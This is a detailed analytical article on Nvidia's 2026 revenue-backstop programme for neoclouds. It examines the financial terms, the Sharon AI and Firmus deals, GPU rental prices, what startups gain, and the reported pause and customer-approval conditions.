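Nvidia may therefore attract the neoclouds with the fewest alternatives. Some will be good businesses that are merely new, but others may struggle to borrow because lenders have correctly judged them to be risky. Nvidia has to work out which are which, and banks have less reason to help because they can rely on rent from Nvidia.

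### What the returns depend on

How fast rents fall matters most. Nishball and colleagues start with a rent of $6.75 and put Nvidia's share of the neocloud's revenue at about 18% over the full six years. If Nvidia's share of the excess stays at 40%, a rough calculation from their published figures gives an average rent of about $4.30 over the six years and about $3.80 over the last five. The neocloud would keep about $3.50 of the $4.30.

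That is less than the $4.00 it could get from a six-year customer, even though startups pay more at first. Much of the money arrives in the first year, which raises the internal rate of return, but a neocloud that has the choice might reasonably prefer the steadier contract.

If rents over the last five years averaged $3.00 an hour instead of $3.80, the neocloud would keep about $2.64 instead of $3.12. It would lose $0.48 an hour and Nvidia would lose $0.32. The revenue share softens a moderate fall in rents even when the backstop isn't in use, because Nvidia collects less as rents fall. It also reduces the neocloud's gains if rents are higher than expected.

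Kress gave some reason to expect high rents in the near future. She told investors in August that every cloud Nvidia serves was using its GPUs fully, and that supply would remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028. Nvidia has an obvious interest in making that forecast, although its sales have been consistent with it. Even if she is right, January 2028 is early in a six-year contract that began in 2027. Most of the return depends on what happens before and shortly after that date, but the loan would still have years to run after it.

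Nvidia's own sales also affect rents. Every new GPU it sells competes with those already in neoclouds' data centres, and a new generation that does the same work more cheaply puts downward pressure on rents for older ones. The revenue share gives Nvidia some incentive to keep rents up, but a small one compared with its incentive to sell hardware. On the August call, Kress said the programme could bring in "billions in revenue over the medium to long term", while Nvidia's data-centre business had just brought in $89 billion in three months.

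The equipment may also cost more than it did when Nishball and colleagues built their model. Kress said in August that, after a sharp rise in memory chip costs, Nvidia's price increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027. A neocloud that buys after that will have to charge higher rents to earn the same return, and will need a higher backstop price to borrow the same proportion of the equipment's cost.

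The figures above also assume Nvidia's share stays at 40%, although The Information reported that it falls over time. If so, the neocloud would keep more of the rent in later years, which would improve its return somewhat. The same reduction in the first year would help more, because the excess over the backstop price is largest then and the money arrives soonest.

Finally, the neocloud still needs a data centre, which Nishball and colleagues warn is hard to secure even with a backstop. A late building would badly hurt returns in this model because rents are highest in the first year. The neocloud would miss some of the months at $6.75, and its GPUs would already be older when it started renting them out.

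## What have the first two partners, Sharon AI and Firmus, gained?

Sharon AI and Firmus, both Australian neoclouds, announced their agreements with Nvidia in June 2026, shortly before Nvidia advertised the offer on 1 July. Both gained Nvidia's backing for very large projects, but neither was due to switch on any GPUs under these agreements before 2027.

| Stage | Sharon AI in Australia | Firmus in Batam, Indonesia |
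| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | 72 megawatts, up to 40,000 GPUs | 360 megawatts, up to 170,000 GPUs |
| Financed | $1.6 billion raised in June for the whole company; loans still under negotiation in August | Flotation of up to $5.5 billion dropped in October; talks with Nvidia about an investment |
| Built | Data-centre space secured | Campus under development |
| Switched on | Due in the first half of 2027 | Due from the first quarter of 2027 |
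| Rented | $4.9 billion guaranteed by Nvidia over six years; talks with startups in August | $25–30 billion expected over six years from customer contracts |

The industry describes the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW), a unit of electrical power. Sharon AI's 72 MW works out at 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, about as much as an electric heater uses.

### Sharon AI's guarantee

Sharon AI installs Nvidia GPUs in other companies' data centres and rents them out. Sharon AI (2026) reported revenue of only $1.9 million for the second quarter of 2026.

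In June Sharon AI announced a six-year agreement with Nvidia for 72 MW of new capacity in Australia and up to 40,000 GB300 GPUs. It said this brought its total capacity to 132 MW, with 102 MW "now contracted to end customers". The 102 MW appears to include the 72 MW that Nvidia guaranteed, which would leave only about 30 MW contracted to other customers.

Sharon AI's agreement guarantees at least $4.9 billion of revenue over six years, or about $817 million a year. James Manning, the company's chief executive, explained the terms on 6 August in the *Q2 2026 SharonAI Holdings Inc Earnings Call* (2026).

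If the guarantee covers all 40,000 GPUs for every hour of the six years, it comes to $2.33 per GPU-hour, close to the $2.36 in Nishball and colleagues' example. If it covers only some of the GPUs, as Kress's description of the programme suggests, the hourly price is higher.

Sharon AI could earn much more than the minimum. A few days before the call, it signed a five-year, $373 million contract for 2,048 B300 GPUs, a closely related model, at about $4.16 per GPU-hour. As an illustration, if the Nvidia-backed GPUs rented for the same price and Nvidia took 40% of the excess, the share Nishball and colleagues assumed, Sharon AI would keep $3.43 an hour and Nvidia would get $0.73. With all 40,000 GPUs rented, Sharon AI would take in about $1.2 billion a year before costs, and Nvidia about $256 million.

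Manning said startups were asking for several times more GPUs than the project would have. He also said the programme had "put us on the map" with customers Sharon AI hadn't known before. He planned to install the GPUs in the first half of 2027 and to be charging for all of them by the third quarter. But in August he had no customer contracts for this capacity to announce, and was still telling investors to expect them.

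### Where Sharon AI's money came from

Sharon AI raised $1.6 billion in June through a private placement, a sale to selected investors rather than the public. About $900 million came from shares and pre-funded warrants, which let investors pay almost the full price of a share now and receive the share later. The other $700 million came from convertible notes, loans that investors can exchange for shares.

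The notes pay 4.75% interest, less than half of what CoreWeave's unsecured bonds paid in July. Investors will accept a low rate on convertible notes because they can profit if the shares rise. The low rate saves Sharon AI cash, but its existing shareholders may have to give up more of the company. Sharon AI had 11.8 million ordinary Class A shares at the end of 2025 and 35.7 million by the end of June, not counting any the warrants and notes might add.

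The rising share price also caused most of Sharon AI's $430 million loss in the second quarter. It made the company's convertible notes more valuable to their holders, which led to a $400 million accounting charge. Sharon AI ended June with $1.86 billion in cash.

Nvidia's promise probably helped with the placement, which happened the same month. But it wasn't the only factor, since Sharon AI had already raised $350 million from convertible notes in April and signed contracts worth $2.2 billion with other customers by May.

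The cash won't pay for everything Sharon AI needs. In Nishball and colleagues' model, a neocloud that rents all its supported GPUs to Nvidia roughly breaks even. If that holds for Sharon AI, buying and running the 40,000 GPUs would cost around $4.9 billion over six years. The company must also buy equipment for its other customers. Manning said in August that it was "very advanced" on loans and that technical checks for the lenders were complete, but he wouldn't discuss the interest rate.

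### Sharing revenue with two parties

Sharon AI has a second revenue-sharing arrangement, unrelated to Nvidia's offer. In January, Sharon AI (2026) announced an investment of up to $200 million from Digital Alpha, an investment firm. In this kind of facility, the investor provides cash upfront rather than a guarantee and collects part of the company's later revenue.

Nvidia's share of Sharon AI's revenue comes only from the GPUs it supports. If Digital Alpha's share came only from other equipment, the two arrangements would hardly affect each other. If it came from all of Sharon AI's revenue, both parties would have a claim on the rent from the GPUs Nvidia supports, and the contracts would have to specify who gets paid first.

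If a second investor were entitled to a hypothetical 10% of all revenue, then on a GPU rented at $4.16 an hour, Nvidia would take $0.73, the investor would take $0.42, and the neocloud would keep $3.01. If the investor's 10% applied only to what remains after Nvidia's share, the investor would take $0.34 and the neocloud would keep $3.09. The order in which Nvidia and the investor take their shares makes little difference while rents are high.

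The difference matters more to a bank when rents are low. At the guaranteed price of $2.33, Nvidia takes nothing, but the second investor still takes $0.23 of the revenue the bank was counting on for loan repayments. The bank would lend less, just as it would if the guaranteed price were 10% lower.

A bank would therefore probably want each loan instalment paid before the investor received its share. The neocloud could also put the supported GPUs in a separate subsidiary and exclude that subsidiary's revenue from the investor's agreement. If the neocloud failed, a promise of future revenue would be worth little unless the investor also had a legal claim on particular assets. The bank would normally want first claim on the GPUs.

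### Contracts waiting to become revenue

By November, Sharon AI had about $9.6 billion of contracts, according to *What Does Sharon AI Do?* (Sean, 2026), an analysis for the investment site Second Order. Nvidia's guarantee made up $4.88 billion. The other $4.7 billion was more than twice the $2.2 billion in May, so Sharon AI had also become much better at winning ordinary customers. But GPUs were scarce, and it might have found many of these customers without Nvidia's help.

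When startups rent the supported GPUs, their contracts will replace parts of the $4.88 billion instead of adding to it.

Very little of the total had turned into revenue. Sean reports that Sharon AI had revenue of $9.9 million and a net loss of $43.8 million in the third quarter. That revenue was five times the previous quarter's. Nvidia's guarantee alone would bring in about 20 times Sharon AI's annualized third-quarter revenue each year.

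Sharon AI said the power was on at all 12 sites where it had contracted customers. But customers start paying only after they have tested and accepted their clusters, the groups of linked GPUs they are renting. At the end of September, Sharon AI had $1.39 billion of construction in progress on its books, compared with $89 million of technology equipment. Customers had paid about $0.8 billion in deposits, but a third party typically holds that money until they accept their clusters.

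Sharon AI's revenue timetable has slipped slightly. In May, Manning expected annualized revenue to reach at least $470 million by the end of 2026, MarketBeat reported. By November, the target was to go from $50 million in September to $400–450 million in January 2027. Meeting it depended on two large clusters passing their tests in December and January. The company expected to be charging for 30 of its 129 contracted megawatts from January.

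Sharon AI's contract with the cloud company ESDS shows how long this can take. Capital Brief's *Sharon AI shares surge on USD1.25b GPU cloud deal* reported that Sharon AI had to deliver about 8,200 GPUs to ESDS by 16 September. The contract should bring in about $250 million a year for five years. In September the whole company was earning at a fifth of that rate, so ESDS can't yet have been paying in full.

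All of this concerns customers Sharon AI found itself. It will have to install, test and hand over the Nvidia-backed GPUs in the same way, and there are nearly five times as many as in the ESDS contract.

### Firmus and the Batam campus

Firmus announced a partnership with Nvidia that runs to 2034 and centers on a 360 MW campus on the Indonesian island of Batam, near Singapore. Firmus would get up to 170,000 GPUs during 2027 and 2028, more than four times as many as Sharon AI. The GPUs would come from both the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin.

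Firmus is developing the Batam campus with the Singapore company DayOne and planned to open it in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia*. Only a first stage would open then, since the GPUs are to arrive over two years. The campus is meant for many AI startups, whereas Firmus's Australian projects mainly serve hyperscalers. The Tech Capital reported that the startups would not have to underwrite large infrastructure commitments themselves.

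Firmus expected to receive $25–30 billion from committed offtake contracts over the partnership's first six years (Bushell-Embling, 2026, *Firmus partners with NVIDIA on Indonesian AI 'factory'*). That would be a remarkable amount for startups to have promised before the campus opened, and Nvidia may be one of the customers. Sharon AI counts Nvidia's guarantee as one of its customer contracts.

Subtracting Sharon AI's $4.9 billion from the $36 billion of commitments in Nvidia's filing leaves about $31 billion for Firmus and anyone else. Nvidia's guarantee could therefore account for all of Firmus's $25–30 billion, though these figures don't prove that it does.

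The hourly price also fits a guarantee, or a mix of guarantee and ordinary rentals. If all 170,000 GPUs ran for the full six years, $25–30 billion would be $2.80–$3.36 per GPU-hour. The real price must be higher because many of the GPUs will arrive later, but Vera Rubin GPUs should also cost more per hour than the GB300s in Sharon AI's deal.

### The failed flotation

Firmus had raised money easily before it tried to list its shares. Rallies' *Nvidia-Backed Firmus Secures $505M at $5.5B Valuation for APAC AI Expansion* reports that a $505 million round brought its fundraising to $1.35 billion in six months. Firmus planned to spend the proceeds on 36,000 Nvidia GPUs in Australia and Singapore. It also had a multibillion-dollar contract with an unnamed global technology company for about 18,400 GB300s in Melbourne, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed AI Startup Firmus Signs New Contract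 Ahead of IPO* (2026).

Firmus then sought up to $5.5 billion on the Australian stock exchange, as Dina reports. The sale would have valued it at about $30 billion, more than five times its $5.5 billion valuation in the earlier round. Global investors were hard to persuade, and Firmus abandoned the listing in October. John Pearce, investment chief of a large Australian pension fund, said Firmus had a compelling story but not "a compelling valuation".

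The failure shows that Nvidia's backing couldn't persuade investors to pay whatever Firmus asked. It doesn't show that they thought the Batam campus was a bad idea, because Pearce was objecting to the price. When Firmus announced the campus, its co-chief executive Tim Rosenfield told Bloomberg that volatility in AI shares was "largely irrelevant" to how it was building the business, but a few months later that volatility greatly affected how Firmus could fund it.

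Even with a generous bank loan, Firmus would need a lot of money from shareholders. If equipment for Batam cost $10 billion, or less than $60,000 per GPU, and lenders advanced 70–80% of that, Firmus would still have to raise $2–3 billion. The $10 billion is an illustration, not a published budget, and some of the spending could wait until 2028.

In October, The Information reported that Nvidia, already a shareholder in Firmus, was discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars more in the company. That would replace less than a fifth of what Firmus had hoped to raise. It would also increase Nvidia's stake in a company that buys its GPUs and whose rent Nvidia has agreed to support.

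### Are these the small players?

Sharon AI began 2026 with $71 million in cash and almost no revenue. By the end of June it had 26 times as much cash, and its existing shares were worth roughly $2.5 billion at the price investors paid in the private placement. Firmus was larger, and private investors already valued it at $5.5 billion. Both companies are still much smaller than CoreWeave.

However, the two companies are not as short of cash as some of July's headlines suggested. Both could raise money and had large customers of their own, so they could probably have bought some GPUs without Nvidia. They would have struggled to finance this much capacity for startups. Nvidia's guarantee seems to have made the most difference to Firmus's plans, since its Batam project is for a different kind of customer from its Australian ones.

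The two deals are little evidence of whether Nvidia would support a neocloud that wanted a few hundred GPUs for local businesses, because even the smaller project, Sharon AI's, involves 40,000.

Nvidia may have other partners. It called Sharon AI and Firmus "among the first", and its $36 billion of commitments is large enough to include others. If all of Firmus's expected $25–30 billion came from Nvidia's guarantee, other neoclouds would account for about $1–6 billion. If Nvidia had guaranteed Firmus less, their share could be much larger. Sharon AI was still counting Nvidia's full guarantee in November, after the reported pause of some deals, but that doesn't rule out a delay to its project.

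## Do AI startups get more GPUs, shorter contracts or lower prices?

By early December 2026 the offer had not given startups access to any GPUs, because the machines that Nvidia supports at Sharon AI and Firmus were not due to run until 2027. Shorter contracts seem the most probable benefit for startups once those machines are running. Whether startups will also get more GPUs depends on who would otherwise have bought them, and the offer gives neoclouds no obvious reason to lower their prices.

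### Renting GPUs in the first half of 2026

Startups looking for GPUs that spring often couldn't find any. For *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis asked cloud companies for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, and half of the companies had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some customers were offering Amazon $14 an hour for a B200 on its spot market, where clouds sell spare capacity. Others divided up their rented clusters and sublet the pieces.

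Large AI labs made the shortage worse for everyone else. They usually sign for four or five years and take at least 50 MW at a time, enough for about 24,000 GB300s. But in early 2026 they also took shorter contracts to get extra capacity and renewed contracts for their old H100 clusters, which kept those GPUs off the market.

By July, even well-funded startups had to compromise. Nishball and colleagues describe startups that paid more upfront than they wanted to, signed longer contracts, rented fewer GPUs or settled for a different model, and often had to accept a start date far in the future. Only a few neoclouds still offered one-year rentals, and some of those wanted up to 100% of the contract's value upfront.

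Nishball and colleagues use a price of $6.75 an hour per GPU for a one-year GB300 rental. At that price, renting 1,000 GPUs for the year costs about $59 million. A startup would need all of that before serving any customers if it had to prepay in full, or about $15 million with a 25% prepayment.

A longer contract has a lower hourly price but commits the startup to spending much more in total. At about $4.00 an hour for six years, the same 1,000 GPUs would cost $35 million a year, or $210 million in total. The startup would have to renew its one-year contract three times at $6.75 an hour before it had spent more than that. Startups also tend to raise money in rounds, and many would rather rent a large cluster for a year, use the results to raise the next round, and then rent again.

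Nishball and colleagues say companies that sell inference were "completely unwilling" to sign for more than a year and would sooner go without GPUs, while AI labs would commit for three years or longer. Startups in general seem more willing to sign longer contracts. In the spring, SemiAnalysis had found startups and smaller labs mostly on contracts of one to three years, with a growing number asking for more than four.

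### Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI

The three startups Nvidia named all sell inference. They run AI models on GPUs and let other companies use those models over the internet, so a business can add AI to its product without managing machines. They also help customers fine-tune models, which means training an existing model further for a particular job.

The startups' demand for GPUs depends on what their customers do. A customer testing a new feature might need a handful of GPUs this month and several hundred by the summer, or it might drop the feature. NVIDIA acknowledged this in the July post, writing that the startups' customers needed "commercial flexibility as products move from pilot to production". If an inference company promises its customers flexibility and then signs a five-year lease, it takes on the risk that they will leave before the lease ends.

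Prices add to that risk. Inference companies rent GPUs by the hour and generally sell their output by the token. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents rose in 2026 while token prices plunged. Phillips attributes the plunge to cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company's GPU rent rose by 20% while its token price fell by 20%, it would have to sell 50% more tokens per GPU-hour to keep rent at the same share of its revenue.

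These companies are a sensible example. They use a lot of GPUs and have investors' money to pay for them, but they can't offer a neocloud the five-year contract that its bank would like.

### How a backstop could shorten contracts

Without a backstop, a neocloud financing 10,000 GPUs would look for one customer to rent them all for five years. With a backstop, its bank can rely on Nvidia instead, so the neocloud can rent 500 GPUs each to 20 startups for a year. If five startups leave, the neocloud looks for replacements while Nvidia pays for any idle GPUs it has guaranteed.

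The neocloud also needs less cash from its customers, because the bank's loan pays for most of the equipment. If the equipment costs $60,000 per GPU (a round number for illustration) and the bank lends 70–80% of that, the owners still have to find $12,000–18,000. A 25% prepayment on a one-year rental at $6.75 an hour comes to about $14,800, which would cover most or all of that. A neocloud short of capital would therefore still be tempted to ask for a prepayment, and in a market with more renters than GPUs it would probably get one.

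The published terms don't require short contracts either. According to Nishball and colleagues, a neocloud can rent to any customer for any length of time it thinks commercially reasonable. They find that one-year rentals earn it the best return of the backstopped options they modelled. But that depends on rents not falling much, and a cautious neocloud might prefer a three-year customer at a lower price. Sharon AI has described two ordinary customer contracts, one with ESDS and one for 2,048 B300s, and both run for five years.

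Startups would probably get some contracts of a year or less under the offer, because a neocloud that signed only long contracts would be paying Nvidia for a guarantee it hardly needed. The number of short contracts depends on how the neocloud's managers feel about risk.

### More GPUs, or the same GPUs for someone else?

Nvidia's guarantee can help Sharon AI borrow the money for 40,000 GPUs, but it doesn't cause anyone to manufacture 40,000 more. If Nvidia is already selling everything its suppliers can make, Sharon AI's GPUs would otherwise have gone to another buyer.

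Startups could still benefit, because Sharon AI intends to rent out those GPUs, while a hyperscaler might have kept them for its own products. But the hyperscaler would still want the computing power, and might rent some of it from neoclouds. If it lost 40,000 GPUs and rented a hypothetical 15,000 elsewhere, other renters would gain only 25,000. AI labs were already competing with startups for shorter rentals in the spring.

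Accounts differ on what was holding the market back. Nishball and colleagues say data centres were the constraint in 2025 and chip production in early 2026, and that financing had become one of the biggest obstacles by the middle of that year. Kress told investors in August that supply would remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. They could both be right, because a small neocloud can be short of money while the whole market is short of chips. In that case, lending the neocloud money mainly improves its place in the queue for chips.

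The total supply of GPUs might grow over several years, since orders from well-financed neoclouds could persuade Nvidia and its suppliers to expand production. The new chips would also need space in data centres. Some people in the industry worry that Nvidia will deliver more chips in the coming years than data centres can install, according to Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian article on GPU rents.

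The known projects are also small compared with Nvidia's sales. Sharon AI and Firmus expect up to 210,000 GPUs between them. At $60,000 each, the equipment would cost $12.6 billion, about a seventh of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for a single quarter. Deliveries run through 2028, so even if the true cost were twice as high, the effect on total supply would be hard to notice. But 210,000 GPUs would be a lot for a few hundred inference startups.

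In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* cast doubt on the shortage by reporting a sudden oversupply. Parekh wrote that Anthropic was returning chips, and that new restrictions on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia GPUs abroad could free up more. Сизов reports that the head of the neocloud General Compute estimated those restrictions would return perhaps 1 gigawatt of computing capacity to the market, which he called a lot but not enough to cause an extraordinary glut. That capacity would come from existing GPUs and is more than twice the 432 MW that Sharon AI and Firmus plan together.

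If servers are going unsold, chip supply is no longer the limit, and financing could increase the number of GPUs in use. Whether it does depends on why the servers are unsold. A neocloud with customers waiting but no loan could buy them and rent them out with Nvidia's help. If there were no customers, Nvidia would end up renting the servers itself. Startups would also need the programme less then, since a neocloud with idle machines will usually agree to a short contract anyway.

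### Would a supported neocloud charge less?

A neocloud that gives Nvidia part of the rent it charges above the backstop price still keeps some of the gain from raising prices. The backstop may even push prices up, because the neocloud loses less money when a GPU sits idle.

Say that a neocloud charging a rent of P finds customers for a fraction q of its GPUs. Without a backstop, its average revenue per GPU-hour is qP. With a backstop price of B and a revenue share of s, each idle GPU earns B and each rented one earns B + (1 − s)(P − B), so the average becomes:

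B + (1 − s) × q × (P − B)

The neocloud can't change B or s once it has signed, so it picks the rent that maximises q(P − B). That favours a higher rent with fewer customers.

Suppose a cloud could rent out either all its GPUs at $5.00 an hour or 70% of them at $6.75. This example uses Nishball and colleagues' figures of $3.68 for B and 40% for s.

| Rent charged | GPUs rented | Average revenue without the backstop | Average revenue with it |
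| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5.00 | 100% | $5.00 | $4.47 |
| $6.75 | 70% | $4.73 | $4.97 |

Without the backstop, the neocloud would charge $5.00 and rent out all its capacity, but with it the neocloud would earn more by charging $6.75 and having Nvidia pay for the 30% left unrented.

This simplified case assumes that Nvidia guarantees every GPU and that the contract treats each one separately. Nvidia would lose out if a neocloud behaved like this, so the contracts may well require neoclouds to make a serious effort to rent out their GPUs, but Nvidia hasn't published any such term. A small neocloud with many competitors also has little freedom to set its price.

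Competition is the more promising way to get lower prices. If several supported neoclouds were all trying to fill space with one-year customers, they might have to undercut each other. But startups may save less than the gap between the one-year price of $6.75 an hour and the six-year price of $4.00 suggests, because most of that gap exists because everyone expects rents to fall. The rents in Nishball and colleagues' model appear to average about $4.30 over six years, so a startup that kept renewing would pay only about 30 cents an hour more than one that signed for all six. If competition removed that premium completely, the startup would save around 7%.

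### What happened to GPU rents

Rents were higher in autumn 2026 than a year earlier on most measures. The one-year H100 prices that Nvidia cites, about $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, came from SemiAnalysis. Each is the middle of a fairly wide range in the price history beside the firm's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Both prices are for customers who pay 25% in advance, so a startup that couldn't do that would presumably have paid more. SemiAnalysis also arranges some rentals, which adds to its interest in a busy market.

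The same price history lists the H100 as sold out from February to April for customers who wanted no commitment. NVIDIA put the median on-demand price across cloud companies at about $2.00 in October 2025 and $2.70 in June 2026.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed neocloud rentals stood at $2.74 in mid-October, up 4.6% in 30 days, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The index gives more weight to larger rentals, which may get a discount, and advertised rates are only asking prices. Сизов collected prices for the newer B200 from several index providers, including the data firm Ornn, in early December.

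| Date | GPU and type of rental | Price per GPU-hour | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | H100, one year | $1.45–1.95 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | H100, one year | $2.00–2.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| April 2026 | H100, one year | $2.10–2.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2026 | H100, completed neocloud rentals | $2.74 | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | H100, advertised on-demand rate | $3.53 | EconoTimes |
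| Early September 2026 | B200, hourly, two indices | $5.52 and $6.38 | Сизов |
| Early December 2026 | B200, hourly, the same two indices | $6.62 and $8.92 | Сизов |

The rows come from different kinds of rental, so $2.35 in March and $2.74 in October don't show a 17% rise. The two B200 indices are easier to interpret because each can be compared with its own earlier values. SemiAnalysis's rose by 20% in three months and Ornn's by 40%. A third index, which S&P had launched only a week earlier, put the B200 at $8.24.

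Advertised prices can look much lower, depending on which GPUs are grouped together. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found a median of $5.45 in November for the newest group of GPUs and $1.60 for the H100's generation. But the newest group includes the RTX 5090, a gaming card, and the H100's group includes the older A100 and the less powerful L40S.

The reports of falling rents in late November are harder to reconcile with these indices. Parekh wrote that SpaceX, which rents out part of its huge stock of GPUs, had cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. The new price is still higher than any of the B200 indices. Ornn's head of markets told reporters that on-demand rents had dipped slightly, and only once, when the restrictions on Chinese users came in.

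Indices can also be slow to reflect a sudden fall. SemiAnalysis rejects price changes that look implausibly large, and when a source stops reporting, it carries the last price forward for a while. Brokers may notice trouble sooner, because companies with GPUs to get rid of call them first. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported in early December that, according to brokers, some AI startups were quietly trying to offload GPUs. These startups may have signed for too much during the shortage. If so, the inference companies that refused to sign for more than a year seem to have chosen well.

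Nvidia's offer can't have had much effect on any of this. The GPUs it supports weren't running yet, so they hadn't eased the shortage in the summer or added to the surplus in November. At most, the expectation of more GPUs might have made a few renters more willing to wait.

### Who has rented the supported GPUs?

Neither Sharon AI nor Firmus appears to have named a startup that has signed for supported capacity. In November Sharon AI was still counting Nvidia's full guarantee. Contracts with startups would have begun to replace that guarantee, so few, if any, seem to have signed by then. There is also no sign that Baseten, Fireworks AI or Together AI has rented from either company under the programme.

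Without signed contracts, there are no contract lengths or prices to examine. The closest thing to a promise is a report that startups at Firmus's Batam campus won't have to underwrite large infrastructure commitments themselves. That would be a real improvement on what startups faced in July, but it's unclear whether they could sign for three months or would have to sign for three years.

Nvidia also said in its July post that startups could get GPUs without waiting for someone to choose a site, secure power and build a data center. The Next Web took this to mean that neoclouds would sell capacity that already existed. Any established cloud company can do that, but Nvidia's first two partners couldn't yet. A startup that contacted Sharon AI on the day of the announcement would have had to wait until sometime in the first half of 2027. In the spring, when the market was tightest, SemiAnalysis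 was finding new capacity that would be available in about five months.

The post says the programme is also for research organisations and "regional AI players". Companies in Australia and South-East Asia may well benefit because the first two projects are there. Some of them want their data to stay in the country, which is roughly what Manning meant by calling Sharon AI's project "sovereign" infrastructure.

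Nvidia has not announced a discount for universities or set aside any GPUs for them. A research group might want a short contract, since it often needs a cluster for one project and then not again for months. But 64 H100s for three months would cost about $380,000 at October's price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, and Nvidia's guarantee to the neocloud won't help a group that can't afford that.

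## What conditions did Nvidia attach, and why were some deals reportedly paused?

On 27 August 2026, eight weeks after Nvidia announced its offer, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some of the deals. The Journal's unnamed sources said Nvidia had stepped back from the programme the week before and might revise it or merge it into another.

The sources described two conditions that don't appear in Nvidia's July post. Nvidia had told some neoclouds that they could rent out the GPUs only to customers it approved. It had also signalled that it wanted several smaller AI companies to share the capacity, rather than one large customer taking it all. Some potential partners resented this degree of control. Some Nvidia employees also warned current and potential customers that the programme could attract scrutiny from antitrust authorities.

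PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pulls Back on AI Cloud Financing Plan as Antitrust Questions Mount* (2026) adds that, under the initial proposal, Nvidia could have taken 50% of revenue above the guaranteed minimum. PYMNTS got this from BigGo Finance, which was citing other media, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. In Nishball and colleagues' first-year example, raising Nvidia's share from 40% to 50% would reduce what the neocloud keeps from $5.52 to about $5.20 per GPU-hour.

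### How much is confirmed?

In response, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the model "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Tom's Hardware treated this as a denial in *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026) said only that Nvidia did not confirm the pause. The Next Web's reading seems better, because a programme can stay in place while some of its deals are on hold.

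Nvidia confirmed the guarantee, the revenue share and $36 billion of commitments in its filing and earnings call. The reports of the pause, the approval rule, the preference for small customers and the employees' warnings come from the Journal's unnamed sources. Nobody has publicly identified the paused deals. The Next Web noted that neither Sharon AI nor Firmus had said whether its agreement was among them.

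Kress presented the revenue share to investors as a promising source of income on 26 August, even though Nvidia had supposedly paused some deals a few days earlier. She could have been describing agreements already signed while others were on hold. The $36 billion covered commitments as of 26 July, so it is of little use in judging the status of deals still under negotiation in August.

PYMNTS points out that the reason for the pause is also uncertain. Partners had complained and employees had raised legal worries before the pause, but that doesn't prove either caused it. Nvidia might have wanted to change the terms for commercial reasons, such as having more applicants than it was willing to guarantee.

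The approval rule seems to conflict with what Nishball and colleagues wrote in July, that a neocloud was "of course free to rent to any other customer". They were describing the programme in general, so Nvidia may have imposed the rule only in some deals. Or it may have made its wishes known without writing them into a contract.

Nvidia's documents don't settle whether it restricts which customers a neocloud can serve. They let a neocloud replace Nvidia with another customer without asking Nvidia, but a contract could allow that and still limit who the new customer may be. The unpublished criteria for the revenue share could just as easily concern how much revenue the neocloud has earned as who its customers are.

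### Who should choose the customers?

Without a rule to prevent it, a neocloud could use Nvidia's guarantee to get its loan and then rent all the capacity to one large customer. A single large AI lab renting its usual minimum of about 24,000 GPUs would use 60% of Sharon AI's supported capacity. The customer might also be a hyperscaler, since Nvidia said on its August call that hyperscalers were buying neocloud capacity to supplement their own data centres.

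A cautious neocloud would be tempted to rent to one long-term customer rather than a succession of startups. On Nishball and colleagues' figures, which assume a 40% share for Nvidia, a customer paying $4.00 an hour for six years would leave the neocloud with about $3.34 an hour, compared with an average of about $3.50 from startups. By accepting about 16 cents an hour less, the neocloud could avoid the risk of falling rents and the work of finding new customers every year. Its shareholders might well approve, but startups would get nothing from the arrangement.

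Nvidia has a financial reason to care about tenants too, since it pays if they leave and nobody replaces them. But that doesn't explain why it would prefer several startups to one large company with an excellent credit rating. The preference makes more sense if Nvidia wanted to widen access or build up customers other than the largest buyers.

The rule gives the main supplier of AI chips a say in which AI companies can use them. A startup that Nvidia rejected might never find out why, or even that Nvidia had made the decision. Nvidia also owns shares in AI companies, including frontier labs (the developers of the most advanced models), in which it has invested nearly $50 billion. It could therefore be approving or rejecting competitors of companies it partly owns. Its reported preference for smaller customers suggests it isn't favouring the big labs, but it could still favour some small companies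 over others.

Neoclouds also have practical objections. Asking for approval takes time and means showing their customer lists to a supplier that also supports their competitors. If 500 GPUs stood idle for two weeks while Nvidia considered a customer willing to pay $6.75 an hour for each, the neocloud would lose about $1.1 million in rent, although the guarantee might cover part of it.

Rejecting customers can be expensive for Nvidia too. In the same example, with a backstop price of $3.68 an hour and a 40% share, Nvidia would lose $1.23 an hour in revenue share for each GPU. If the GPU stayed empty, Nvidia would also have to pay the $3.68. For 1,000 GPUs over a year, the total would be about $43 million. This assumes the guarantee still applies when Nvidia turned the customer away, and a neocloud would be wise to get that guarantee in writing.

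In a shortage, though, another customer would quickly take the GPUs, so Nvidia would lose almost nothing from the rejection. Nvidia could therefore be most selective when startups had the fewest alternatives.

Nvidia could protect access without vetting each customer by capping the share of supported GPUs that any one customer can rent. With a 20% cap, for example, Sharon AI would need at least five customers to rent out all its supported GPUs, and each could rent up to 8,000. A neocloud could check the limit itself, and a startup would know whether it qualified. A cap would be less precise than vetting, since five large companies could still rent all the supported GPUs, but Nvidia could also limit customers' size.

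Nvidia also has protection against potential losses on its separate guarantees of neoclouds' data-centre leases. The neoclouds have put $712 million in escrow, an account held by a third party, according to Nvidia's July-quarter filing. That is about a fifth of the most Nvidia could owe on those leases.

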